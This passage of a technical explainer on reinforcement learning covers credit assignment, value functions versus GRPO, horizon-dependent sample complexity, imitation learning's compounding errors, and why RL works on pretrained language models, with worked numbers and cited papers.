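| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The value moves back one situation per episode. Once the estimates are accurate, the errors can also be used to assign credit to actions. In the toy problem with $T$ choices, the expected reward is one half until the choice that matters, then becomes 1 or 0. The error is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ at that choice and 0 at all the others, so a single episode gives the exact gradient. In the algebra example, squaring twice would get a negative error if it lowered the chance of success, and introducing $u$ would get a positive one, even though both were part of the same successful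 attempt.

An accurate value function therefore replaces the teacher who names the right choice, but the learner has to train it on the same late results. This moves the problem of assigning credit from the policy to the value function, where it becomes the problem of predicting how an episode will end from what has happened so far.

### Waiting for the outcome or trusting an estimate

With the Monte Carlo method, the learner waits until the episode ends and then moves every estimate towards the actual result instead of the next estimate. This is clearly better in the five-step chain, where all five estimates would reach 0.5 after one episode and 0.97 after five.

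The chain involves no luck, though. Suppose a chess program has reached a certain position in 1,000 games and won 300 of them. It then reaches the position through a new opening and happens to win. Monte Carlo gives the opening a score of 1, which depends more on the rest of that game than on the opening. Temporal-difference learning gives it about 0.3, because it draws on the 1,000 earlier games.

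Choosing between real outcomes and estimates means trading variance against bias. Real outcomes are right on average but vary with everything that happens after the action. Using estimates reduces this variance but introduces bias until the learner has corrected the estimates. For example, $V(s_1)$ was still 0 after the first two episodes of the chain, although both had succeeded.

Discounting involves a similar trade-off. With $\gamma$ below 1, a reward $k$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^k$ of its size, which reduces the noise from distant events. But at $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.00004 of its size, so the learner would almost ignore the final answer to a long problem. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) notes that language model training commonly uses $\gamma=1$.

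PPO uses a compromise known as generalised advantage estimation. It credits an action with the errors at its own step and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda=0$, only the next estimate counts. At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave $R-V(s_t)$, the real outcome minus the current estimate. Values in between mix the two. But a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 causes the same problem as a discount of 0.99, because an action early in a long answer gets its credit almost entirely from estimates. Several recent methods therefore set $\lambda$ closer to 1 for longer answers.

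### Redistributing the reward

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analyses how delay affects both approaches. For Monte Carlo, every random event between the action and the reward adds to the variance of the result. For temporal-difference learning, the paper proves that the estimate $i$ steps before the last receives a first update of only $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward. In the table, $V(s_1)$ is four steps before the last, and its first update is $0.5^5$, or 0.03. With a delay of 100 steps, the first update would be about $4\times10^{-31}$.

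Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay. They had in mind agents that take varied routes, which is the more realistic case. For a learner that keeps repeating one route, the table suggests slower growth. The later updates are much larger than the first, and the number of episodes grows roughly in proportion to the delay. With 100 steps and the same learning rate, the earliest estimate would reach 0.5 after about 200 episodes.

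RUDDER replaces the backward passing of values with a recurrent network trained to predict the final reward at every step. The network processes an episode in order and can store information from earlier steps. When a step changes the prediction, RUDDER assigns the difference to that step as an immediate reward. If the final reward is pass or fail and the predictions are perfect, each step's reward is exactly the amount by which it changed the probability of success. A correction at the end of the episode accounts for any remaining error, so the total reward and the best policies stay the same.

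These differences resemble temporal-difference errors, but the network learns from the results of completed episodes rather than from its own estimate at the next step. Information about a reward therefore doesn't have to be passed back one step at a time.

In one of RUDDER's test problems, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the right pair far faster than temporal-difference methods, and the gap widened as the delay grew.

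RUDDER's benefit was much less clear on 52 Atari video games. PPO with RUDDER ended with a higher score than PPO alone on 29 games and a lower one on 23. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The gains were considerable on four games the team had chosen for their delayed rewards. The team also acknowledged that the recurrent network had trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution could create misleading rewards. Later researchers tried simpler schemes. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists one that divides the reward equally among the steps.

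### Why language models dropped value functions, and whether they still do

A value function trained alongside a policy is called a critic. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded without one. Critics took up memory and were often wrong. No two long answers share the same text, so a language model's critic, unlike the chess program, almost never encounters the same situation twice and has to generalise from similar ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that developers commonly built the critic from a reward model, so its estimates were biased from the start.

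Qi and colleagues found several faults that were easier to fix. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so anything short of a nearly perfect score would point to a fault in the method. Every real reward was 0 or 1, but their critic predicted rewards outside that range. When they trained it on targets that included its own earlier predictions, it appeared almost perfectly accurate, yet the policy's training remained unstable. Limiting the critic's predictions to the possible range and training it on actual results made learning much more stable. On larger problem sets, the repaired method matched or outperformed a GRPO variant. Both methods used the same total number of attempts, but the GRPO variant made 16 at each problem and the repaired method made one.

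Developers have another reason to use a critic when they train agents. GRPO cannot score an attempt until the whole group has finished, and some attempts take far longer than others. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this wait by using one attempt per task, with a critic that is updated twice as often as the policy. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, this method raised a model's success rate from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same stabilising changes reached 27.0%. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the method in its agent training.

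That result depended on an unreleased critic that had extensive training of its own. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without that extra training and found that GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while the critic-based method did better on tasks with many turns.

Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, and found that whether a critic helps depends on how many episodes go into each update. A critic reduces noise, which matters most when episodes are few. Averaging over more episodes also reduces noise, but it can't correct a critic's bias. On mathematics problems, PPO, which uses a critic, led GRPO, which doesn't, by 2 to 3 points with 4 or 16 episodes per update, while GRPO led or tied with 1,024 or more. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 and 512 episodes, and the methods tied with 2,048.

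The agent results come from one training run per condition on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the critics had access to the grading tests. In the control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline ($\lambda=1$) did nearly as well as one whose estimates partly replaced the outcome. Much of a critic's benefit may therefore come from adjusting the baseline during the episode, which does not require replacing the actual outcome with the critic's estimates.

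So value functions now have a use in training language models, but developers still use GRPO, as DeepSeek did for its V4 models in 2026. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that developers can avoid waiting for a group of attempts without bringing back the critic. Its method makes one attempt per task and uses the batch's average score as the baseline, and it remained stable for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model.

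Computing time may determine whether PPO or GRPO is the better choice for long tasks. In the terminal experiments of Wei and colleagues, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours versus 342). At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing time. Generating the attempts already took about 80% of GRPO's computing time, so the longer the episodes become, the more computing time a developer saves by learning from fewer of them.

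## Is delay itself the cause of the difficulty?

Suppose a lock opens only if the learner makes 20 yes-or-no choices correctly, and the learner finds out whether it opened only after the last choice. Researchers call this kind of problem a combination lock. There are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences and only one earns a reward, so a learner that chooses at random needs about a million attempts on average.

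The reward also came at the end in the earlier toy problem, where a single choice determined the result. With 20 choices, the policy gradient's signal in that problem would match its noise after about 20 episodes, because half of all attempts succeed even before any learning. The lock has the same delay but takes about 50,000 times as many attempts.

Changing only the delay does not change how many attempts the lock takes. If the learner has to wait another 1,000 steps for the result, with nothing to choose in the meantime, it still needs about a million attempts. Random guessing would also take about a million attempts if the learner entered all 20 choices in one step, as a single number between 1 and 1,048,576, and got the result immediately. The lock is a hard exploration problem because success is rare and a failure gives no hint about where to look next.

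Better feedback removes the difficulty. The learner needs only one demonstration of the right sequence, or one attempt in which it is told whether each choice was right, because each step has only two options. Even if each attempt ends at the first wrong choice, the learner needs only about 11 attempts. It guesses wrong at about ten of the 20 steps, each wrong guess ends one attempt, and the final attempt succeeds.

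A better starting policy also makes the task much easier. A learner that already chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step opens the lock with probability $0.9^{20}=0.12$, or about once in eight attempts. If it trains with GRPO in groups of 16 attempts, 87% of the groups contain a success, compared with about one group in 65,000 for a learner that chooses at random.

| Accuracy at each step | Attempts per success, 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
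|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | $10^{30}$ | $10^{301}$ |
| 90% | 8.2 | 38,000 | $6\times10^{45}$ |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.02 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The table describes tasks with only one right sequence and no way to recover from a mistake, so it overstates the difficulty of most real tasks. It still shows how a long horizon can make a task harder indirectly, by giving the learner more chances to fail.

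### Can long tasks need no more attempts than short ones?

Theorists usually measure difficulty by the number of episodes a learner needs before its policy's average score is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, pointed out that the best results at the time hardly depended on the horizon $T$, although researchers regarded long tasks as very challenging. They suspected that the assumptions behind these results were hiding the difficulty. Most results assumed that no single step could earn more than $1/T$, which rules out one large reward at the end. Jiang and Agarwal proposed replacing this with a limit of 1 on the total reward. They conjectured that the number of episodes would then grow at least as some power of $T$, even with a fixed number of situations and actions.

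In 2020, Ruosong Wang and three co-authors disproved the conjecture by showing that the number of episodes need only grow as $(\log T)^3$. If the horizon $T$ rises from 1,000 steps to a million, that factor rises eightfold. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) explain in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* that the method draws up a list of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every possible environment, and uses each episode to evaluate all of them. The list gets vastly longer as the horizon grows, but the number of episodes depends only on the logarithm of its length. Working through such a list takes an impractical amount of computing.

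Li and colleagues then removed the logarithm as well, and Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, did the same with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which theorists count as efficient. The results compare as follows, with $S$ for the number of possible situations, or states, $A$ for the number of actions, and constants and less important logarithms left out.

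| Result | Episodes needed | Dependence on horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and co-authors, 2020 | a power of $SA/\varepsilon$ | $(\log T)^3$ |
| Earlier algorithm by Zhang, Ji and Du | $SA/\varepsilon^2+S^2A/\varepsilon$ | a power of $\log T$ |
| Li and colleagues | $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$ | none |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | $S^9A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | none |

Removing the last logarithm makes the number of episodes much larger. With ten states, two actions and a margin of 0.1, the formula in the second row gives 4,000 episodes (before its logarithms) and the one in the last row gives 800 billion. Nobody would use the last algorithm in practice, but it shows that a longer horizon does not in itself require more episodes.

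This is possible because a longer episode contains more data. If there are only ten states and the rules never change, an episode of 1,000 steps gives the learner 1,000 examples of what its actions do. The theorems measure data in episodes, though, and the number of steps still grows at least in proportion to the horizon, so a developer who pays for each token a model generates would pay more for long tasks.

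The results also depend on the rules staying the same throughout the episode. If the rules can differ at every step, the learner has $T$ times as much to learn. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of episodes needed must then depend on the horizon, and their figures imply that it grows in proportion to $T$.

The assumption that there are few states matters even more. Suppose the combination lock had two positions after each choice, one on the right track and one off it, and showed the learner which one it was in. Even if the learner didn't know which was which, there would be only 39 states with two actions in each, so it could try every action in every state within 78 attempts. In the original lock, every partial sequence looks different, so there are about a million states and the theorems guarantee nothing useful. A language model has the same problem, since long texts almost never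 repeat.

### Is a good representation enough?

A neural network doesn't need to see the same state twice if it represents similar states in similar ways. But *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that even an excellent representation may not help. Its hard problem is a binary tree of states in which only one final state earns a reward. This is the same problem as the combination lock, with every partial sequence as a separate state.

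The simplest version of the argument uses a representation with a single feature, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. At each step, the policy multiplies the feature by a weight and picks the action with the higher result, so a weight of +1 means yes and a weight of −1 means no. Twenty weights, one for each step, therefore describe the best policy perfectly. But the representation doesn't show which signs are right, so the learner still has about a million combinations to try.

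Du and colleagues extend this result to better representations. In some problems, the learner needs on the order of $\min(2^T, 2^d)$ episodes even if $d$ features single out the best action in every state by a clear margin. It can also need exponentially many episodes when the features predict the value of every policy, but with an error above roughly $\sqrt{T/d}$.

The same features would make supervised learning easy. If the training data came from a fixed set of states labelled with the right actions, the learner would only have to fit a simple classifier at each step. Expert demonstrations would also be enough. In reinforcement learning, the learner needs data from the states that lead to the reward, but it can't know which states those are until it finds the reward.

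These lower bounds apply even to a learner that already knows where every action leads and can start from any state. Du and colleagues therefore say that the difficulty is not exploration in the standard sense, which means discovering how the environment works. The learner is still exploring in a broader sense, because it has to search for the reward.

Du and colleagues also argue that their examples are not pathological, because almost any set of features leads to a hard problem of this kind. That is fair about the features, but the reward in their examples is about as unhelpful as a reward can be, with a single winning state among a million and no partial success. Their theorems show that a good representation does not guarantee fast learning, but not that mathematics or programming problems are hard in the same way.

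### Starting in the middle

Many video games let a player save and return to a difficult point, and a learner in a simulator can do the same. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) describes a problem where this ability exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. The features predict the value of the best policy exactly, and the best action in every state is clearly better than the rest. But there are exponentially many actions, and unless the learner picks the best one, each step has at least an even chance of leading to a dead end. A learner that never picks the best action has at most about a 1 in 500,000 chance of reaching the last of 20 steps. A learner that can start from any state needs only a polynomial number of samples, meaning a number that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size.

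A more realistic simulator lets the learner return only to states it has already visited. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves that this weaker ability is also valuable. The proof assumes that the learner has a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one, and that some fixed distribution over states covers every state that any policy is likely to reach. The paper cites Go-Explore, a program that used resets in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and scored far higher than the best agents trained without them.

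Resets help much less if the learner has only a set of candidate policies and no value functions. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) shows that such a learner can need exponentially many samples even if it can query the result of any action in any state. This result seems relevant to GRPO, which trains a policy without a value function, but the theorem concerns worst cases, and GRPO usually starts from a policy that already earns some reward.

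Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish exploration from error amplification, in which later mistakes mislead the learner about its earlier choices. To study error amplification, they give the learner its starting points instead of making it find them. If half of the starting points at each step of the ordinary lock are on the right track, the learner can begin at the last step and alternate between yes and no until it gets a reward, then move back one step and do the same. Solving the whole lock this way takes about 70 attempts.

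In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, Gene Li (2026) built a lock on which this strategy fails. If the learner starts in the second half, it gets rewards of ½ and 0 equally often, whatever it does. If it starts partway through the first half, the rewards look the same unless every remaining choice is right. The learner therefore can't learn the last choice first, and the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the starting points cover the states well and the best policy is among the candidates.

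Under a stricter condition on the starting points, Li found an algorithm whose cost grows exponentially only with the square root of the horizon. It divides 100 steps into ten blocks of ten, searches at random within each block and works backwards from one block to the next. A block has only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sequences, and errors multiply at the nine boundaries between blocks instead of at every step. Li also proved that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general. (GPT 5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, produced these results with Li, so reinforcement learning's theory now owes something to its products.)

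Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a case where learning is tractable without value functions. The learner must be given good starting points and be able to return to states it has visited, and the environment must have few underlying states, even if they can look very different. A learner that starts with little knowledge can therefore make up for it with better access to the environment.

### Does imitation escape the horizon?

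Prediction does not avoid these problems altogether, even though one demonstration opens the lock. A model that has learned to predict an expert's actions still has to act on its own predictions, and *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that its mistakes can compound. If a self-driving car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera records a view that is missing from competent drivers' data, so the car is more likely to make another mistake.

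Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it remains in familiar states, and after one mistake it gets everything wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ errors, so the expected total is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Over 1,000 steps, with a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, a learner that never recovers from a mistake would make about 50 errors on average, compared with 0.1 for one that recovers each time. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction, gradually replacing the expert's policy with the learner's. On-policy distillation of language models is similar, because the teacher rates text that the student wrote.

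LeCun and others have suggested that compounding errors may be a fundamental limitation of models that generate text one token at a time. But Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that the number of demonstrations an imitator needs doesn't have to grow with the horizon. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for next-token prediction. If one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

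$$\text{expert's average score}-\text{learner's average score}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate models, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and the score for a whole episode lies between 0 and 1. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the learner's score is at most 0.06 below the expert's, regardless of how many tokens each demonstration contains.

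This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who start from a fixed error rate per step. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which can lower the error rate enough to make up for the extra steps, provided the number of candidate policies doesn't grow too fast with the horizon. Language models meet this condition fairly well because they use the same parameters at every position.

The more doubtful assumption is that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly, since no network can reproduce the distribution of all human text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without this assumption, next-token prediction can amplify the unavoidable error of the best candidate by a factor proportional to the horizon. They also show that no other training objective that adds up a loss for each token avoids this amplification. Some methods avoid it in principle but need an impractical amount of computing.

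Imperfect demonstrations are another problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that an imitator learning only from recorded demonstrations can need exponentially many of them once the expert's error rate reaches about $1/T$, where $T$ is the sequence length. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly one mistake, and human writing can easily contain that many. The paper argues for on-policy distillation instead.

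The problem is worse for robots because small errors in position can grow at every step. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that an imitator's error can grow as $2^T$ over $T$ steps even if it predicts the demonstrator's actions well. Many robots choose several actions at a time, a method called action chunking, which reduces the worst-case growth to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for chunks of $k$ actions. Over 20 steps, chunks of five reduce the worst-case growth factor from about a million to about 1,296.

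Chunking shortens the horizon from 20 decisions to four, but this is not necessary for the improvement. The paper also tested robots that made a new decision at every step using an observation from several steps earlier. They did about as well as the robots that used chunking, and the mathematical guarantee is the same. Both methods probably help because the robot acts on older observations, which keeps its latest errors from affecting its next action.

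### Where the exponential costs come from

Learning from a delayed reward does not necessarily take more attempts if the learner can recognise a small number of recurring states. When the number of attempts does grow exponentially, it is because the learner lacks data from the states that matter. A reinforcement learner may have to make many correct choices before it sees any reward, while an imitator's mistakes can take it to states that its demonstrations never covered. Prediction is easier mainly because someone else has already collected the right data, and it loses some of that advantage when the model starts to act.

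The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to learn by reinforcement. A learner that gets 99.9% of steps right can feasibly learn a task of 1,000 steps, while one that gets 90% right and can't recover from its mistakes has almost no chance. Delay adds noise and computation in both cases, but how often the learner succeeds at the start depends on what it knew before reinforcement learning began.

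## Why does reinforcement learning succeed on pretrained language models?

Pretraining gives reinforcement learning a policy that already succeeds some of the time. A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer on average once in $10^{50}$ attempts. R1-Zero started with a pass rate of 15.6%, and at that rate 93% of groups of 16 attempts at a problem would contain at least one success.

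Next-token prediction never rewards a model for solving anything, though, so it isn't obvious why it should produce such a policy.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain this head start in terms of coverage, the degree to which a model already gives non-negligible probability to good answers. They measure it by comparing the model $\hat\pi$ with $\pi_D$, the distribution that produced the training data:

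$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a complete response from the data distribution, and $N$ is a number of attempts. The formula gives the share of responses to which the model assigns too little probability by a factor of $N$ or more, so a low value means good coverage.

The prediction loss can hide this kind of neglect because it is an average. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with one correct solution in the data. Model A gives every solution a probability of one in 1,000. Model B gives 90 of them a probability of one half and the other ten $5\times10^{-28}$.

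| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per solution | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts | 1.6% | 90% |
| Problems solved at least once in 10,000 attempts | nearly 100% | 90% |

With 16 attempts per problem, GRPO would get almost no training signal from model A and a great deal from model B. With 10,000 attempts, A would be the better starting point. Both models have the same loss, so a developer can't use it to choose which one to train.

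Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed, where a model makes $N$ attempts and a grader picks the best. They say coverage's role is less well understood in methods like GRPO.

The paper's main result explains why next-token prediction produces coverage. The obvious argument uses the excess loss, meaning the loss on a whole response beyond what a perfect model would have, and gives a bound that is too weak for long responses. The fraction of responses left uncovered after about $N$ attempts is at most the excess loss divided by $\ln(N/e)$, but the excess loss adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 10,000-token solution has an excess loss of 100, so this bound guarantees coverage of 90% of solutions only with about $e^{1000}$ attempts.

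The theorem gives a much better bound. Leaving out constants and a small approximation term, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\ln N}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{n}+\frac{C_{\text{coarse}}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Both $C$ terms measure how many different models the training could have chosen between. $C_{\text{fine}}$ counts small differences between models, and $C_{\text{coarse}}$ counts only very large ones. The length of the response can enter only through these terms, and for simple linear models it does so as a logarithm.

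The bound works because of the logarithm in the loss. Each training example that a model underrates by a factor of $N$ adds at least $\ln N$ to its loss, relative to the true distribution. A model that underrated many examples would therefore fit the data noticeably worse than an available alternative, and training would not select it. A few underrated responses can still make the loss enormous. If one kind of answer occurs in one text in 10,000, a training set of 1,000 texts may contain no example of it. A model that then gives that answer zero probability has an infinite expected loss, even though the texts it fails to cover are only 0.01% of the total.

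In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss at the end of training likewise grew in proportion to the length of the answer, while coverage stayed about the same. Coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the loss kept improving, and it predicted success better than the loss did when the model had many attempts.

The theorem assumes that one of the available models matches the data exactly. It guarantees coverage only of what the data contain, so it helps with a task only if the corpus includes good answers to that task.

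### Learning parity from rare worked answers

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this process on a task simple enough that each stage can be followed. The model reads $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product, or parity. For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the answer is −1. The training data mix short answers, which give only the product, with long ones, which give the running product after each number (here +1, −1, +1, +1, −1), so that the last entry is the answer.

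Long answers, which list each running product, are easy to learn because each entry is the previous one multiplied by the next input. Short answers, which give only the final product, are extremely hard to learn because changing any single input flips the product, so a model that uses only 49 of the 50 inputs does no better than chance. Researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn this product, called parity, in one step, even though training by prediction gives them the right answer every time.

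In the main experiment, $d$ was 50 and a quarter of the training answers were long. After training on next-token prediction with about 10 million examples, the model was still right only half the time under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each position. But it had learned the long format, and when it sampled from its probabilities instead, it wrote a long, correct answer a quarter of the time. Otherwise it wrote a short guess that was right half the time, for an accuracy of $0.25+0.75\times0.5=62.5\%$.

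Greedy decoding hid this ability because the model had also learned how rare long answers are. All long answers begin with the first input, and so do half of the short ones, so the first input is the most probable opening token. Of the answers that open this way, 60% stop there and 40% continue. Greedy decoding therefore stops there and outputs only the first input, which matches the product half the time. If a share $p$ of the training answers is long, the probability of continuing is $2p/(1+p)$, which exceeds one half only when $p$ is above one third. In the experiments, accuracy jumped from chance to 100% at about that share.

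Reinforcement learning only has to change the mixture. In its simplest version, called STaR, the model writes answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. All the long answers survive but only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double in each round:

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}.$$

The share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%, so one round is enough to pass the threshold. Starting from 1%, it would take six rounds, and starting from one in a million, it would take 19. Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simplified linear model that the total number of training steps grows only polynomially with $d$, provided that long answers are not exponentially rare.

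GRPO rewarded the model only for the final token and raised its greedy accuracy from chance to 100% with a tiny fraction of the samples used in pretraining. The model's answers grew from one token to 50. When GRPO started too early in pretraining, the answers got longer but the model did not always learn the task.

The team found similar behaviour when it trained small models to multiply two numbers. When the numbers had five digits and a quarter of the examples included worked calculations, greedy accuracy was near zero after training on prediction and rose to about 100% with reinforcement learning. When the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the examples included worked calculations, none of the three models learned the long format within 38 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning failed too.

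These experiments show that a sudden rise in accuracy can come from a skill the model already had but seldom used. They don't show how often this happens in practice, because the team had put perfect worked answers to the same task in the training data. In a more realistic test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on grade-school problems, only 5% of which included worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, it soon matched a model trained with worked solutions to every problem, and then kept improving. Its later answers looked different from the training examples, so the team suspects it was drawing on its original pretraining.

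### The base-model barrier

If training on reward mainly makes rare good answers common, the amount of training needed should depend on how rare those answers are at the start. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves this for a simplified language model that learns only how to weight a fixed set of features. Each problem has one correct response of $T$ tokens, with $v$ possible tokens at each position, and the model receives a reward only if the whole response is right.

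Suppose the base model gives the right response a probability of at least $\alpha$. A variant of the policy gradient can then raise this probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

reward queries, leaving out logarithms. A reward query is the grading of one attempt, and $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts therefore needs up to ten times as many queries as one that succeeds once in 100, which is expensive but feasible.

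For a collection of problems, the number of queries needed depends on what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile. If a developer ranks the problems by the base model's chance of solving them, the likelihood quantile at 10% is the chance one tenth of the way up from the hardest. To get the average error down to 10%, the learner needs roughly one divided by this chance in queries (again multiplied by $1/\gamma^2$). If the chance is one in 1,000, training is feasible. But if the base model does no better than random guessing on the hardest 5% of problems, pushing the error well below 5% can take about $v^T$ queries.

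This is the base-model barrier. With 32 possible tokens and responses of 128 tokens, $v^T$ is about $5\times10^{192}$. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no other algorithm that learns only from final results can do much better. (If a grader checks every token, the exponential $v^T$ shrinks to roughly $vT$, or 4,096.)

In a simulation with these numbers, the base model gave the right response a probability below $10^{-12}$ on four of 32 groups of problems. After 4,000 updates with 1,024 attempts each, none of those four groups had improved, but groups that started with higher probabilities did.

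The paper also compares Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Neither model solved the hardest ones in 64 attempts per problem. This is weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could easily fail all 64.

The barrier is a worst-case result. A model may get past it if practice on problems it can solve also improves its chances on problems it can't. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real language models.

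### Do base models catch up when they get more attempts?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this question using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

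Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and visual reasoning gave similar results. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but reduced the range of problems they could solve, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher could extend that range.

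A model with many attempts might guess a numerical answer correctly, so the team read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. There were 25 such problems for each model. The base model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of its problems, and the trained model did so for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result on these problems, and in programming it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

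Pass@k is hard to interpret as a measure of ability because even random typing would solve every problem given enough attempts. The claim that "the base model could already do it" therefore has a clear meaning only for a stated number of attempts. The team used at most 1,024 for its main comparisons, which is a reasonable limit. But reinforcement learning can make a large practical difference without changing which problems a model can solve within that limit. For example, raising the success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to nine in ten would make a previously useless model useful to someone who can't check its answers.

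In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give that year's most detailed evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws on existing skills. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then combined the two models, using the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens, but accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%.

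The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Higher accuracy therefore does not require all of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

Still, 4% of a typical 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, and each of them changes what the base model writes next. The same experiments are also evidence against the idea that training only makes the base model's most likely answers more likely. A sampling method that does this without any training raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. The method did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME. Training with reward evidently taught the model which options to choose, even though the base model could carry out most of the steps that followed.

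### What longer training can add

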